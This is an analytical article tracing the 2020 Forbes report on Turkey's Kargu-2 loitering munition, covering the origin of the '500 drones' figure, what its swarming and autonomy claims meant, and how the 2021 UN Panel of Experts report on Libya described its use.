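# The 2020 Forbes report that Turkey would receive 500 swarming Kargu-2 drones

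## The article, the drone and the order for 500

On 17 June 2020 the American business magazine Forbes published an online article by David Hambling headlined "Turkish Military To Receive 500 Swarming Kamikaze Drones". It was about the Kargu-2, a small armed quadcopter from the Turkish defence company STM. Few people would look the article up today if news outlets around the world had not reported a year later that a machine had killed a person on its own for the first time. The machine in those stories was the Kargu-2, and the evidence was a UN report on the war in Libya.

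Hambling is a London-based journalist with more than twenty years in defence technology who writes for Forbes, New Scientist, The Economist and others, according to his National Security Journal author page, *David Hambling*. Drone Wars UK's *Book Review* quotes the central thesis of his 2015 book *Swarm Troopers*, that large numbers of small, cheap drones will be more formidable than the handful of big armed Predators and Reapers then in service.

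This account of the Forbes article relies on summaries by two other outlets, Turkish Minute, an English-language news site about Turkey, and the Chinese site Huanqiu. Both reported that Turkish forces were about to get 500 Kargu-2s with facial recognition and the ability to attack as a swarm. Turkish Minute added that the army already had small batches of the drone and had reportedly deployed them against insurgents on the Syrian border. In Huanqiu, the reporter 赵 (2020), in *土耳其即将装备500架自杀无人机* ("Turkey will soon field 500 suicide drones"), identified Forbes's source for the order as a 15 June story from Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state-run news agency. The Huanqiu summary also said that one soldier can control a group of 20 drones and that STM considers the drone much cheaper than an equivalent missile.

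### The drone

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by diving into a target. The press calls such weapons kamikaze or suicide drones. They differ from ordinary guided missiles mostly in when soldiers choose the target. Soldiers usually need to know roughly what they are shooting at before they fire a missile, but they can launch a loitering munition first, look around through its camera, and then pick a target or give up.

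STM (Savunma Teknolojileri Mühendislik, roughly "defence technologies engineering") makes the Kargu and also designs warships. It describes itself as an affiliate of the Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), the Turkish government's arms procurement body (STM, 2021). The company is therefore closely tied to the state office that buys the drone, and most of the published figures about the Kargu come from one or the other.

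The 2020 reports agree that the Kargu-2 weighs about 15 pounds (6.8 kg), flies for half an hour and carries a warhead of about three pounds. According to Turkish Minute, in the standard mode an operator up to six miles away flies the drone directly, and once the operator spots a target, the drone locks on and dives. The operator can also send it to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation, according to The War Zone, an American defence news site that covered the same order. The reports list a daylight camera, an infrared camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. STM's current specifications include the two cameras, with tenfold optical zoom, but no lidar.

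If the Kargu-2 finds no target, it can return and be used again. Forbes compared it on this point with the Switchblade, a loitering munition that US special forces use. The Switchblade is single-use and has a much smaller warhead.

Forbes gave the drone's top speed as about 90 mph, or 145 km/h. Other published specifications put it at 72 km/h, including Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017), a report from the Colombian arms fair where STM launched the drone. STM's *KARGU* brochure lists 72 km/h as the cruise speed and 150 km/h, about 93 mph, as the "maximum attack speed", which the drone reaches in a dive. STM's *KARGU* product page gives the same two speeds, with the cruise speed as 20 metres per second and the dive speed as "~150 km/s", an obvious misprint for km/h.

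Other specifications also changed. At its 2017 launch, the drone weighed 6.2 kg, had a range of 5 km and could fly for only ten minutes. STM now lists a weight of 7.7 kg, a flight time of 30 minutes, and a range of 6.5 km with the control unit's own antenna or 10 km with an external one. The name does not reliably show which version a writer means. Army Recognition was already calling the drone "Kargu 2" in 2017, but in 2019 Turkish newspapers used "Kargu-2" for a new, improved generation of the Kargu.

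Then there are the warheads. The 2020 accounts list three:

- a fragmentation charge, for people and light vehicles
- a thermobaric charge, which kills by blast and heat in confined spaces, for buildings and bunkers
- a shaped charge, which focuses its explosion into a narrow jet, for armour

It is doubtful that soldiers had all three warheads in 2020. In *KARGU UAV with Armor-Piercing Warhead Secures First Export Deal* (2025), STM says it succeeded in fitting an armour-piercing warhead "last year", meaning 2024. Its current brochure lists an anti-personnel munition with 840 metal fragments and a proximity fuse, and an armour-piercing one that can penetrate 300 mm of steel, but no thermobaric option. Turkish reports from 2019 mention several types, so STM may have had earlier warheads that it later dropped or replaced. But in 2020 the fragmentation warhead was probably the standard fit, and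 the armour-piercing shaped charge was probably advertised but not yet in service.

### Where the 500 came from

The figure goes back to June 2020, when STM let Anadolu's reporters into its plant at the Ostim Technopark in Ankara for the first time. On 20 June, STM reposted the resulting article on its own site as *AA TOURS STATE OF THE ART TURKISH UAV MAKER* (2020). According to the article, STM was preparing to deliver "installments of over 500 Kargu orders" to Turkey's security forces "in the coming term".

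That English is awkward and easy to misread as saying that 500 drones were about to leave the factory. The Turkish text is clearer. Haber.aero's *Otonom drone Kargu'da hedef ihracat*, credited to Anadolu, says that STM has taken orders for more than 500 Kargus and is delivering them in batches. It says separately that the company is preparing for a new delivery soon, whereas the English combines the two statements. The management of the industrial zone, OSTİM (2020), drew on an STM press release for its notice of 15 June, which also says that the batch deliveries have begun. On the same day the Turkish trade magazine C4Defence (2020) wrote that the Kargu had "already received more than 500 orders".

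So 500 was a running total of orders, part of which STM had already filled. Forbes's headline presented it as one large coming delivery, which was not exactly wrong, since most of the drones may well have been still to come. The headline also described the customer and the product a little more narrowly than the Turkish reports, which list the gendarmerie and law enforcement as users alongside the army and refer throughout to the "Kargu", without the 2. The total could therefore include first-generation drones.

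Earlier figures help show what made up the total, though they do not settle it. In September 2019, Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army's inventory as of 2020* reported that 30 upgraded Kargus would enter service from the following year. The article also shows why the numbers in circulation need to be treated with caution. It quotes STM's head, Murat İkinci, as saying that each drone weighs "less than 70 kilograms", although the real weight is a tenth of that, and it says the 30 drones could destroy a brigade and a warship.

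Three months later, Daily Sabah's *Hundreds of new generation kamikaze mini drones to join security forces* (2019), again from an Anadolu report, described a contract between STM and the SSB for a much larger number of Kargu-2s, 356. Later accounts often misdate this purchase to January 2020, when the drones were already arriving. On 30 January İsmail Demir, the head of the SSB, announced on Twitter that the security forces had the first batch, as Daily Sabah's *Domestic kamikaze mini drones delivered to Turkish security forces* (2020) reported the next day.

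In its June 2020 coverage, The War Zone asked whether the 500 drones included the 356, but could not answer because Anadolu had given a total without saying which contracts it covered. Turkey had ordered more than 850 drones if the 500 were in addition to the 356, but if the 356 were included, there was much less new information in June than the headlines suggested.

The second reading fits the other numbers better. According to the same Daily Sabah report on the 356, STM had delivered 115 earlier Kargus by December 2019, the first ten as a gift. With the 356, that makes 471, so one small further order would take the total past 500. Adding the 30 drones from September 2019 gives 501, but that is probably a coincidence, because those were upgraded models due in 2020 and may well have been among the 356. "Has received orders for over 500" is also how a company describes its total orders to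 date. A new contract for 500 would have been the drone's largest, and STM and the SSB would probably have announced it as such, as they did with the smaller one. This is an inference, and neither has published a breakdown.

### What became of the number

The claim changed as other writers repeated it. The War Zone wrote that Turkey "reportedly plans to buy" more than 500 drones in the near term, which turned orders STM had already booked into a future purchase. It also wrote that Anadolu had reported that STM was expecting to deliver the drones "to the Turkish armed forces on June 15, 2020". The date is that of Anadolu's report, but it can be read as the delivery date. A month later Katoch (2020), a retired Indian general, wrote in the aviation magazine article *Turkey's Swarm Drones* that STM was due to hand over more than 500 drones on 15 June. Much of the surrounding text follows The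 War Zone nearly word for word, so the misreading probably started with its ambiguous sentence.

An online encyclopedia entry on the Kargu lists Turkey's holdings as "500 operational", but the source it cites, Anadolu's report from the factory visit, was about orders.

The last public count of Kargu drones delivered to Turkey is 115, from December 2019, and those were older models. After that, the SSB kept announcing deliveries without giving numbers. It gave no figure for the first batch of Kargu-2s in January 2020 or for the "new deliveries" that C4Defence reported on 4 April. Two years later, Demir announced another delivery in a post that Defence Turkey's *New KARGU Deliveries to Security Forces* (2022) reprinted, but the only number in the post concerned exports. STM may have delivered 500 or more by then. Even a full delivery record would not support "500 operational", because every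 successful attack uses up a drone.

### Sales abroad

In June 2020 the Kargu had no announced foreign buyer. STM was negotiating with three countries it did not name, after trials in tropical, desert and tundra conditions. It announced its first export contract on 21 July 2021, again without naming the customer, and promised delivery within the year. By April 2022 Demir put exports at more than 200 drones.

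Azerbaijan may have received Kargus nine months before the drone's official first export. Photographs from October 2020, during its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, showed more than two dozen Kargus purportedly in Azerbaijani service, although the defence publisher Janes notes that nobody could confirm the location. Better evidence that Azerbaijan has the drone came in June 2024, when a video of an exercise there showed a Kargu control unit with its buttons labelled in Azerbaijani.

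In May 2025 STM reported more than ten user countries on three continents. The first sale to a European member of NATO followed in January 2026. STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026), dated 16 January, describes a contract with a country in both NATO and the European Union for the Kargu and the Alpagu, STM's smaller fixed-wing loitering munition. STM is to mount both on armoured vehicles and supply the software that connects them. Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reports that the company confirmed the deal to Janes that month but did not name the buyer.

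The January announcement said that STM's small drones, taken together, had users in 15 countries on four continents. By September 2026, *STM, Millî Savunma Teknolojileriyle Üç Kıtada Gücünü Sergiliyor* (2026), on the Turkish defence site Savunma Günlüğü, reported more than 15 countries for the Kargu alone. Either sales had grown again, or the figure for all the drones had been applied to the Kargu, the best known of them.

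## What "swarming" and "autonomous" meant in 2020

The Forbes headline called the 500 drones "swarming", but Turkish Minute's summary of the article described swarming as a "forthcoming addition" and the Kargu-2 as "highly autonomous". People use "swarming" and "autonomous" for anything from a decades-old autopilot function to a machine that chooses whom to attack, so the claims mean little unless we know which abilities STM had in 2020.

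### Swarming

Twenty drones that attack at the same moment are not necessarily a swarm, since someone may simply have launched them together. Drones hit Saudi oil-processing plants in September 2019 and halved the country's oil output. According to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, each one appears to have flown to its own preset coordinates rather than communicating with the others to pick targets.

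Drones flying in formation under one operator may need little autonomy. *Drone Ordusu Cepheye Gidiyor* ("The drone army is going to the front"), a 2019 article from STM's think tank, STM ThinkTech, illustrates this with the light show at the Winter Olympics in South Korea, where Intel flew 1,218 drones at once. An operator ran the show from a central computer, and every movement was programmed beforehand. The article contrasts this with a flight of 30 small drones by researchers from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, in which the drones shared their positions and obstacle warnings with one another.

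A swarm in the strict sense is a group of drones that coordinate with one another like this. If two armed drones in a swarm find the same truck, one can go and look for another target, and if the enemy shoots one down, another can take over its target. In a mass launch, a person has to decide in advance how the drones will handle such events.

STM's early statements do not make clear which of these it had. According to STM ThinkTech, the company presented its first "multi-drone operations", with about 20 Kargus, at the IDEF arms fair in May 2019. That phrase could describe a mass launch or a formation flight as well as a true swarm. In September STM's head, Murat İkinci, described something closer to a true swarm to the newspaper Hürriyet. He said that each drone in a squadron has its own mission, and that if one is attacked or fails, the others "will be able to replace it" (Daily Sabah's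 translation). Two months later *Slippery Slope*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX (Slijper 2019), gave the swarm's size as 30. STM had said about 20, so the 30 may come from the batch of 30 upgraded drones that Turkish newspapers were then reporting.

According to Anadolu's factory report of June 2020, which STM reposted, the Kargu could already work "as part of a swarm of up to 20 platforms", and exercises had begun the year before, but STM would be able to offer "full swarming abilities" only in about 12 to 18 months, after a project called KERKES. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that STM had flown about 20 Kargus together and was still writing the software that would let them divide tasks among themselves. The article mentions continuing efforts to improve the "swarm algorithms to perform different tasks", and STM had titled a July 2019 video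 of Kargus in formation "Getting Ready For The Swarm Operation".

The War Zone could not tell in June 2020 how closely STM meant to network the drones, but it pointed out that this might not matter much to the people under attack. One Kargu with a fragmentation warhead can hit a group within a circle about 20 feet (6 metres) across, so even a crude simultaneous attack by 20 of them would cover a large area.

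### KERKES and the later demonstrations

STM told Anadolu that full swarming was due between June and December 2021. In an earlier article, STM ThinkTech gave a target of building prototypes of "highly intelligent" swarms during 2018.

The full name of KERKES is the Global Positioning System Independent Autonomous Navigation System Development Project, with no reference to swarms. A drone with KERKES compares a stored map with sensor readings of the ground below, so it can work out its position when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The SSB signed the contract with STM in August 2019, and STM announced completion in October 2022, ten months after the end of the window it had given Anadolu (STM, 2022).

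Navigating without GPS helps a swarm, because drones that do not know where they are cannot easily keep formation or tell one another where a target is, and a jammer can cut off GPS for all of them at once. *KERKES gives Turkey capability to operate drones in GPS-denied environment* (Özberk, 2022) described the system as a way to control drone swarms under jamming. But KERKES provided navigation, not a way to decide which drone attacks which target. STM integrated it on the Togan, its scout drone, before combat drones such as the Kargu. By June 2025, TurDef's *STM Scores Second Export Success with Armour-Piercing Kargu* listed it among the Kargu's features.

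The swarm took longer to appear in public. At the IDEF fair in July 2025, STM (2025) showed a video of six Kargus carrying a mix of anti-personnel and armour-piercing warheads. They flew in formation, detected a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers, and split up to attack them. In January 2026, STM demonstrated the full swarm of 20, with live warheads, at a firing range in Polatlı, near Ankara. According to STM (2026), one operator controlled the whole group, which flew to the area, split into sub-swarms for three separate targets and attacked all three at once on a single command from the operator. On 20 May 2026, STM repeated the attack with 20 drones at night during EFES-2026, a Turkish military exercise with participants from 50 countries. STM (2026) called it the first live-ammunition swarm attack in any military exercise.

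STM now claims to have a swarm in the strict sense. It describes a group with no central control unit, in which the drones share targets, rank them and carry on if some are lost. A drone with an anti-personnel warhead is supposed to leave vehicles to one with an armour-piercing warhead. The generals and ministers who watched the tests could see 20 drones fly and the targets blow up, but they could not see whether the drones divided the targets among themselves or followed a plan that engineers had loaded beforehand. All the technical detail comes from STM's press releases. A test in which somebody moved the targets or removed a few drones halfway through would provide convincing evidence. STM reported that the January swarm kept going when "certain elements became inoperative", but did not specify what had failed, whether the failures were planned or whether other drones took over the targets.

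The 2026 tests went far beyond anything STM had shown in 2020. The public demonstration of 20 armed Kargus dividing up targets came five and a half years after the Forbes headline.

### Who does what in an attack

"Autonomous" is more ambiguous than "swarming", because a drone can do most of an attack by itself and still leave the decision to a person. An attack with a loitering munition has seven steps. The drone flies to an area. A person or the drone's software then detects a possible target, classifies it (as a truck, a person or a cow, for example), tracks it as it moves, chooses it over other targets and approves the attack. The drone then strikes.

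Autonomous targeting means that the weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that target. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) uses a similar definition, covering systems that select and engage targets on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human inputs". A drone that only flies, detects, classifies and tracks by itself does not meet either definition.

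In 2020 The War Zone described three ways to use a Kargu. The table sets out who performs each step in each of them.

| Step | Manual control | Strike on fixed coordinates | Area search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the area | Operator | Drone | Drone, to an area the operator sets |
| Detect | Operator, on the video feed | Nobody | Drone |
| Classify | Operator | Nobody | Drone |
| Track | Drone, once the operator has locked it on | Nobody | Drone |
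| Choose | Operator | Operator, by entering a location | Drone |
| Approve | Operator | Operator, by sending the drone there | Nobody, but the operator can abort while the radio link holds |
| Strike | Drone | Drone | Drone |

When given fixed coordinates, the drone is about as independent as an ordinary guided missile. It doesn't need to identify what is at the location and will strike there even if the target drove away ten minutes earlier.

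Area search is the mode that matters for the argument about killer robots. The War Zone wrote that the drone would "detect and engage targets on its own", and that the operator stayed "in-the-loop" because they could redirect it or call it off. This is a generous use of the term. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), a study by the political scientists Bode and Watts of how such weapons change human control over force, describes "human-in-the-loop" systems as ones whose operators must authorise each strike and can also abort it. If an operator who can only abort is distracted, the attack goes ahead.

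The War Zone did not name a source for the area-search mode, but STM's older sales text is consistent with one. According to the version reproduced in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), one soldier can operate the drone "in both autonomous and manual modes", and the drone uses image processing and machine learning to respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." STM also advertised an "autonomous and precise hit". It is unclear from this text whether the autonomous mode requires an operator's permission.

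### The truck and the lost link

Suppose a Kargu is circling over a road and its software recognises a pickup truck. The radio link is working, so the operator also sees the truck. Under manual control, the drone doesn't attack until the operator locks it onto the truck and orders the attack. In the area-search mode, as The War Zone described it, the drone starts its attack, and the operator has a few seconds to notice that the truck is full of farm workers and call it off.

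A hill or a jammer then cuts the link. If the operator had already approved the truck, the drone can finish the dive by following the image in its camera. This is not autonomous targeting, because a person chose the target, although nobody can now stop the drone if a bus pulls up alongside. If the operator had not approved the truck, a drone programmed to require approval must abandon the attack, and can fly home, keep circling or crash itself somewhere harmless. But if it is programmed to attack unless the operator vetoes the target, it will attack, because the operator can no longer send a veto. It then selects and attacks the truck without anyone's approval, with the same camera, software and warhead as before.

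STM lists mission abort and return home among the Kargu's functions, but does not state what the drone does if it loses contact with its operator while it has a target in view that the operator has not approved. The company's announcement about KERKES is ambiguous on this point. Özgür Güleryüz, STM's general manager, said that "when there is no communication" the drone estimates its location from its sensors, "allowing strikes against targets detected by artificial intelligence". The context suggests that he meant communication with satellites, in which case the remark is about navigation. But if he also meant the operator's radio link, he was describing a drone that can strike targets its software has detected while nobody is in contact with it. That reading is plausible because the same announcement mentions the disruption of both GPS and radio-frequency services.

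### "Without human assistance"

The strongest claim about autonomy in reports of the Forbes article is that the Kargu-2 can use deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern image recognition, to "locate, track and identify targets without human assistance". Of the seven steps, this covers detecting, tracking and classifying, and the same passage adds that the drone can fly a route. It does not cover choosing a target, approving the strike or carrying it out. The claim would be true whether the drone waited for orders after finding a truck or attacked it without them.

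A reader could easily miss this, and some people were already making the stronger claim. On 16 June 2020, the day before the Forbes article, *Autonomous 'killer drones' being deployed in war zones* (Griffith, 2020) quoted Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of artificial intelligence who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. Walsh said that Turkish drones on the Syrian border were "fully autonomous" and used face recognition and other AI to "identify, track and kill people on the ground". His wording is very close to the Forbes version, but "kill" includes the three steps that Forbes left out. Walsh gave no evidence for this claim in the article.

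An STM video from April 2018 advertised the "ability to autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of the target coordinates", a phrase that alarmed campaigners in 2019. Slijper quoted it at the start of his report, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) quoted it in a letter asking Turkey's foreign minister whether Turkey would let the Kargu fire on targets it had selected on its own. The question was fair, but the phrase was poor evidence that the drone could select targets, because a person who types in coordinates has chosen the target and the "autonomous" part is the flight. The same video has a more relevant clip, in which the drone appears to detect a parked pickup truck in real time before hitting it, though a viewer cannot tell who approved the strike.

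### Facial recognition

The facial recognition claim goes back to İkinci's interview with Hürriyet in September 2019. In Daily Sabah's version, he said that all the drones in the squadron "have artificial intelligence (AI) and facial recognition systems". That article gets the drone's weight wrong, so it is not a reliable source for technical detail.

Others who drew on the interview made different claims about facial recognition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that STM "will use" it to locate targets. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, wrote that STM was "reportedly developing" it. PAX, announcing Slijper's report, wrote that the Kargu "can select targets based on facial recognition", which presents a feature of the camera software as a way of deciding whom to kill. Judging by Turkish Minute's summary, Forbes was more cautious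 and took İkinci's remark as "suggesting it can seek out specific individuals".

A later STM brochure gives the daylight camera tenfold optical zoom and a resolution of 720p, which normally means a picture 1,280 pixels wide. It does not give the field of view, but 60 degrees without zoom would be ordinary for a small camera. At full zoom, such a camera sees a strip about 11.5 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres. A face 15 centimetres across then takes up about 17 pixels, which is very few for telling similar-looking men apart. At 30 metres it takes up about 55 pixels, which is a reasonable start for face recognition, but the person would notice a quadcopter hovering that close. A lens with a narrower field of view would increase these distances somewhat.

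That is for a sharp picture of someone looking at the camera. From above, the drone's camera will often capture hats and the tops of heads, and at night the drone has to rely on a thermal camera with half the resolution, which does not show faces as they look in ordinary photographs. In good conditions, a Kargu might be able to compare one person with a short list of photographs and show the operator a possible match. But STM has not demonstrated that the drone can find a particular man in a crowd and attack him based on that match.

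İkinci may also have been speaking loosely about software that detects people without identifying them. In 2021, Güleryüz said the drone's AI could tell apart "humans, animals, vehicles, etc." Neither STM's current product page nor its current Kargu brochure mentions facial recognition. The idea was fashionable at the time, and STM ThinkTech's 2019 article on drone armies opens with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny drones hunt people by their faces. The article casts doubt on the real technology, citing a 2016 test in which a drone's software mistook a minaret for a man pointing a weapon.

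### What outside researchers could establish

Nobody outside STM and its customers has published a technical examination of the Kargu's targeting software. Independent assessments rely mostly on STM's own statements, and the company has changed its wording.

In November 2020, sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) still carried the sales text with "autonomous and manual modes". The UN report on Libya then called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system. In STM's next brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, from about 2021, the navigation is autonomous, but the operator carries out the whole strike under what STM calls the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". Bode and Watts judge that STM most likely changed its language and not the drone, and that the UN report probably prompted the change.

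This is persuasive about the timing, but it leaves open what the unchanged drone could do. Either the Kargu could always attack by itself and STM stopped advertising the fact, or it never could and the early advertising oversold it. Bode and Watts lean towards the first. They think the drone may be technically capable of tracking and striking targets autonomously, partly because STM used to describe it that way. They acknowledge that they have not seen any of these weapons tested and found no published specifications for the Kargu's "automatic target recognition system". Of the 24 loitering munitions in their catalogue, the Kargu-2 was one of only two for which they found any reference to AI.

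Some evidence supports the second history. In an STM video from August 2020, months before the UN report, an operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the drone only carries out the dive. More recently, an engineer who worked on the Kargu told an author at CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it "is not programmed to attack targets without human supervision". The engineer is anonymous and has an obvious interest in the answer. "Supervision" is also ambiguous, because it could describe an operator who only watches the screen, ready to abort the attack.

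In 2019, PAX ranked STM as a company of "high concern", a rank it gave to firms that worked on relevant technology and did not respond to a survey in a meaningful way. The rank therefore mostly reflects STM's lack of a meaningful response rather than an assessment of its drone. Thirty of the 50 companies received it, including Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

A comparison with older automatic weapons shows why the missing approval step matters. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes that the users of those systems are on site, know roughly where the weapon will fire, and use it against simple targets such as incoming shells. A Kargu in area-search mode would be miles from its operator, looking for trucks and people, which are much easier to misidentify.

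STM now distinguishes fairly clearly between finding a target and approving an attack, at least for single drones. Its newest Kargu brochure describes a sensor that "can autonomously detect" radio transmitters, such as air defence systems or the controllers of enemy drones, which the drone then attacks "under man-in-the-loop control". This distinction is harder to maintain with a swarm. In the January 2026 test, one operator released 20 drones against three targets with a single command. STM did not specify whether the operator had looked at and approved each target or had approved the attack as a whole and left the details to the software. After the May exercise, Güleryüz praised the swarm's "fully autonomous destruction of targets", while STM still said on its product page that the operator performs the strike.

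## What the UN report said about the Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim that a Kargu-2 attacked people on its own comes from two paragraphs of the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (UN document S/2021/229), submitted on 8 March 2021. The Panel, which had six independent investigators at the time, tells the UN Security Council about breaches of its sanctions on Libya.

The sanctions include an arms embargo, so the Panel mainly wanted to know who had sent weapons to Libya and how. Nobody had asked it to decide which weapons count as autonomous, and diplomats have not agreed on a definition. Paragraphs 63 and 64, which discuss the Kargu-2, are in the chapter on the embargo, where the Panel explains how illegal arms deliveries had changed the course of the war.

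### The offensive

In April 2019, forces affiliated with Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked the capital, Tripoli. The UN and Turkey backed the Government of National Accord, which was based there. The Panel calls the two sides Haftar Affiliated Forces (HAF) and Government of National Accord Affiliated Forces (GNA-AF).

At the end of 2019 neither side was advancing. HAF was stronger in the air, and its Pantsir S-1 mobile air defence systems easily shot down the GNA-AF's Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones. Turkey then sent frigates, anti-aircraft missiles and guns, and military advisers, which cancelled out HAF's advantage. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister in Tripoli, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. GNA-AF units used Turkish howitzers and rocket launchers to break out of Tripoli, and by early June they had pushed HAF away from the city.

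### "Fire, forget and find"

In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating HAF troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" (larger armed drones like the Bayraktar) or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions". The Panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

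The "or" in this passage makes it unclear which kind of weapon hit which convoy. Both kinds probably took part, since in paragraph 64 the Panel describes "continual harassment" of the retreating troops by both. But the Panel doesn't identify any specific Kargu-2 attack by place, date or target. Some later accounts date the attack to 27 March 2020, the day Serraj announced the offensive.

The Panel also used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" very broadly, applying it to the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions", although many loitering munitions strike only what an operator has picked out. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s, does find its own targets. It can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. The Panel's table of weapons delivered to the GNA-AF includes a Harpy, which the Panel identified on 6 April 2020. "Fire, forget and find" describes the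 Harpy well, so the Panel may have had more than one weapon in mind when it wrote that sentence. Still, the Kargu-2 is the only example it named, and it presumably meant the description to cover that weapon.

The Panel most likely meant the Kargu-2's area-search mode when it wrote that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". A Kargu can also finish a strike without a link after a person has locked it onto a target or entered coordinates, but then it doesn't need to "find" a target, which is the word the Panel used. The words "were programmed" also describe the weapons in Libya, which goes further than saying that the Kargu-2 has such a mode.

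A drone that doesn't require a link to its operator may still have one, so an operator could have watched the video and approved every target, with the autonomous setting only as a backup in case the signal dropped. The Panel did not write that any Kargu-2 attacked while its link was off. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". In the same article, by James Vincent, the analyst Zak Kallenborn read the UN report as heavily implying that the attackers had used machine learning. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes the article.

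The claim is stronger in the official French version of the report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which says the weapons "étaient donc réellement en mode d'autoguidage automatique", or "were therefore really in automatic homing mode". This describes what the weapons were doing rather than a capability, and it omits "find". The Spanish version keeps "fire, forget and find" almost word for word.

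### The "significant casualties"

The "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 are losses of Pantsir S-1 systems, although this is the phrase most likely to make a reader think that autonomous drones killed many soldiers. The Panel wrote that the armed drones and autonomous weapons were together very effective against HAF's Pantsirs. It continued, "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". "These" must refer to the Pantsirs because a soldier can't be used in that role, in which a Pantsir's crew switches off the radar and follows targets by camera.

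"Casualties" is an odd word for vehicles, and it has misled careful readers. Vincent wrote in The Verge that HAF had suffered the casualties. The UN's translations of the report also differ. In the French version, Haftar's forces "ont perdu un grand nombre de combattants" ("lost a large number of fighters"), while in the Spanish version the missiles suffered losses. Trimble, in the Aviation Week article *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, also took the casualties to be the Pantsirs.

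It isn't clear that the Kargu-2 had much to do with those losses either. A Harpy cannot find a Pantsir whose radar is off, so something with a camera must have found at least some of the Pantsirs. That could have been a Kargu-2, but a Bayraktar more likely destroyed them, because the Kargu's usual warhead at the time was probably the fragmentation charge.

The Panel did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2, though people surely died in the retreat and some of the destroyed Pantsirs probably had crews inside. McDonald pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, which makes it even harder to determine which weapon caused a given death.

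In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, also noted that no death had been confirmed. He thought the argument over whether this was the first case missed more important legal questions, such as whether the drone could recognise people protected from attack. The laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. A camera might detect that a man has thrown away his rifle, Nasu wrote, but it may not recognise that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries. The Panel did not raise this problem. Its report has a separate section on violations of the laws of war, which covers cases such as an air strike on a military academy in Tripoli but does not mention the Kargu-2.

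### The Panel's evidence

The Panel's formal finding about the Kargu-2 was that Turkey had broken the embargo by supplying it to the GNA-AF. The finding is one line in the table of violations, with the date 27 May 2020 and a reference to annex 30, a one-page infographic. The date, two months after the offensive began, is in a column headed "Date identified", so it is not necessarily a day when anyone used the drone. The Panel calls the Kargu-2 simply a "loitering munition" in both the table and the annex title.

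The Panel left the table's last column blank for the Kargu-2. For some other weapons, it used that column to note its evidence, such as satellite images of Turkish air defence missiles and pictures of wreckage that made it more than 80% confident that a Turkish Anka drone had been in Libya.

There is little reason to doubt that the drone was in Libya. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) cites Turkish military sources who said Kargu-2s had been used there multiple times. The sources were anonymous, but they had no obvious reason to invent this, since it supported the Panel's finding that Turkey had broken the embargo.

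The evidence for how somebody had programmed the drones is much thinner. When the Panel accused the cargo ship Bana of carrying weapons to Tripoli, it could draw on testimony from three crew members, their photographs of howitzers on board and a receipt for fuel delivered in the port. The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own. Footnote 43, at the head of that part of the report, gives the sources for the whole account of how the war changed:

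- confidential military sources
- reports from the UN mission in Libya
- a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, a research institute
- the Panel's own continuing analysis
- an article from the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington
- social media commentary

Hambling's Forbes article is not on this list, and the Panel did not indicate which of these sources its information about the programming came from. Trimble wrote that a footnote attributed the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote, number 47, follows a later sentence about the jamming of HAF's drones.

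The confidential military sources could be very good or very poor evidence, depending on who they were. A Turkish adviser who had set up the drones would know how they worked, unlike a HAF officer who had been under attack from them. The Panel stated that it relied on corroborated evidence throughout, but the pandemic restricted its travel to Libya, and it criticised three countries, including Turkey, for failing to answer its questions about arms supplies properly.

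Olivier Dujardin, an analyst at the French intelligence research centre CF2R, argued in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* ("Did an autonomous suicide drone kill on its own initiative in Libya?") that the Panel had probably extrapolated the claim from advertising documents produced by STM, the manufacturer. This is plausible because STM was advertising an autonomous mode at the time, and the phrase "fire-and-forget" in its 2018 video is close to the Panel's wording. But the phrase is a common military expression, and Dujardin had no direct evidence of where the Panel got its information.

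He also saw little point in using such a drone without a data link. That argument is weaker, because a drone that can keep operating without one is useful wherever someone may jam its signal, and the Panel described heavy electronic jamming in this campaign.

### The denials

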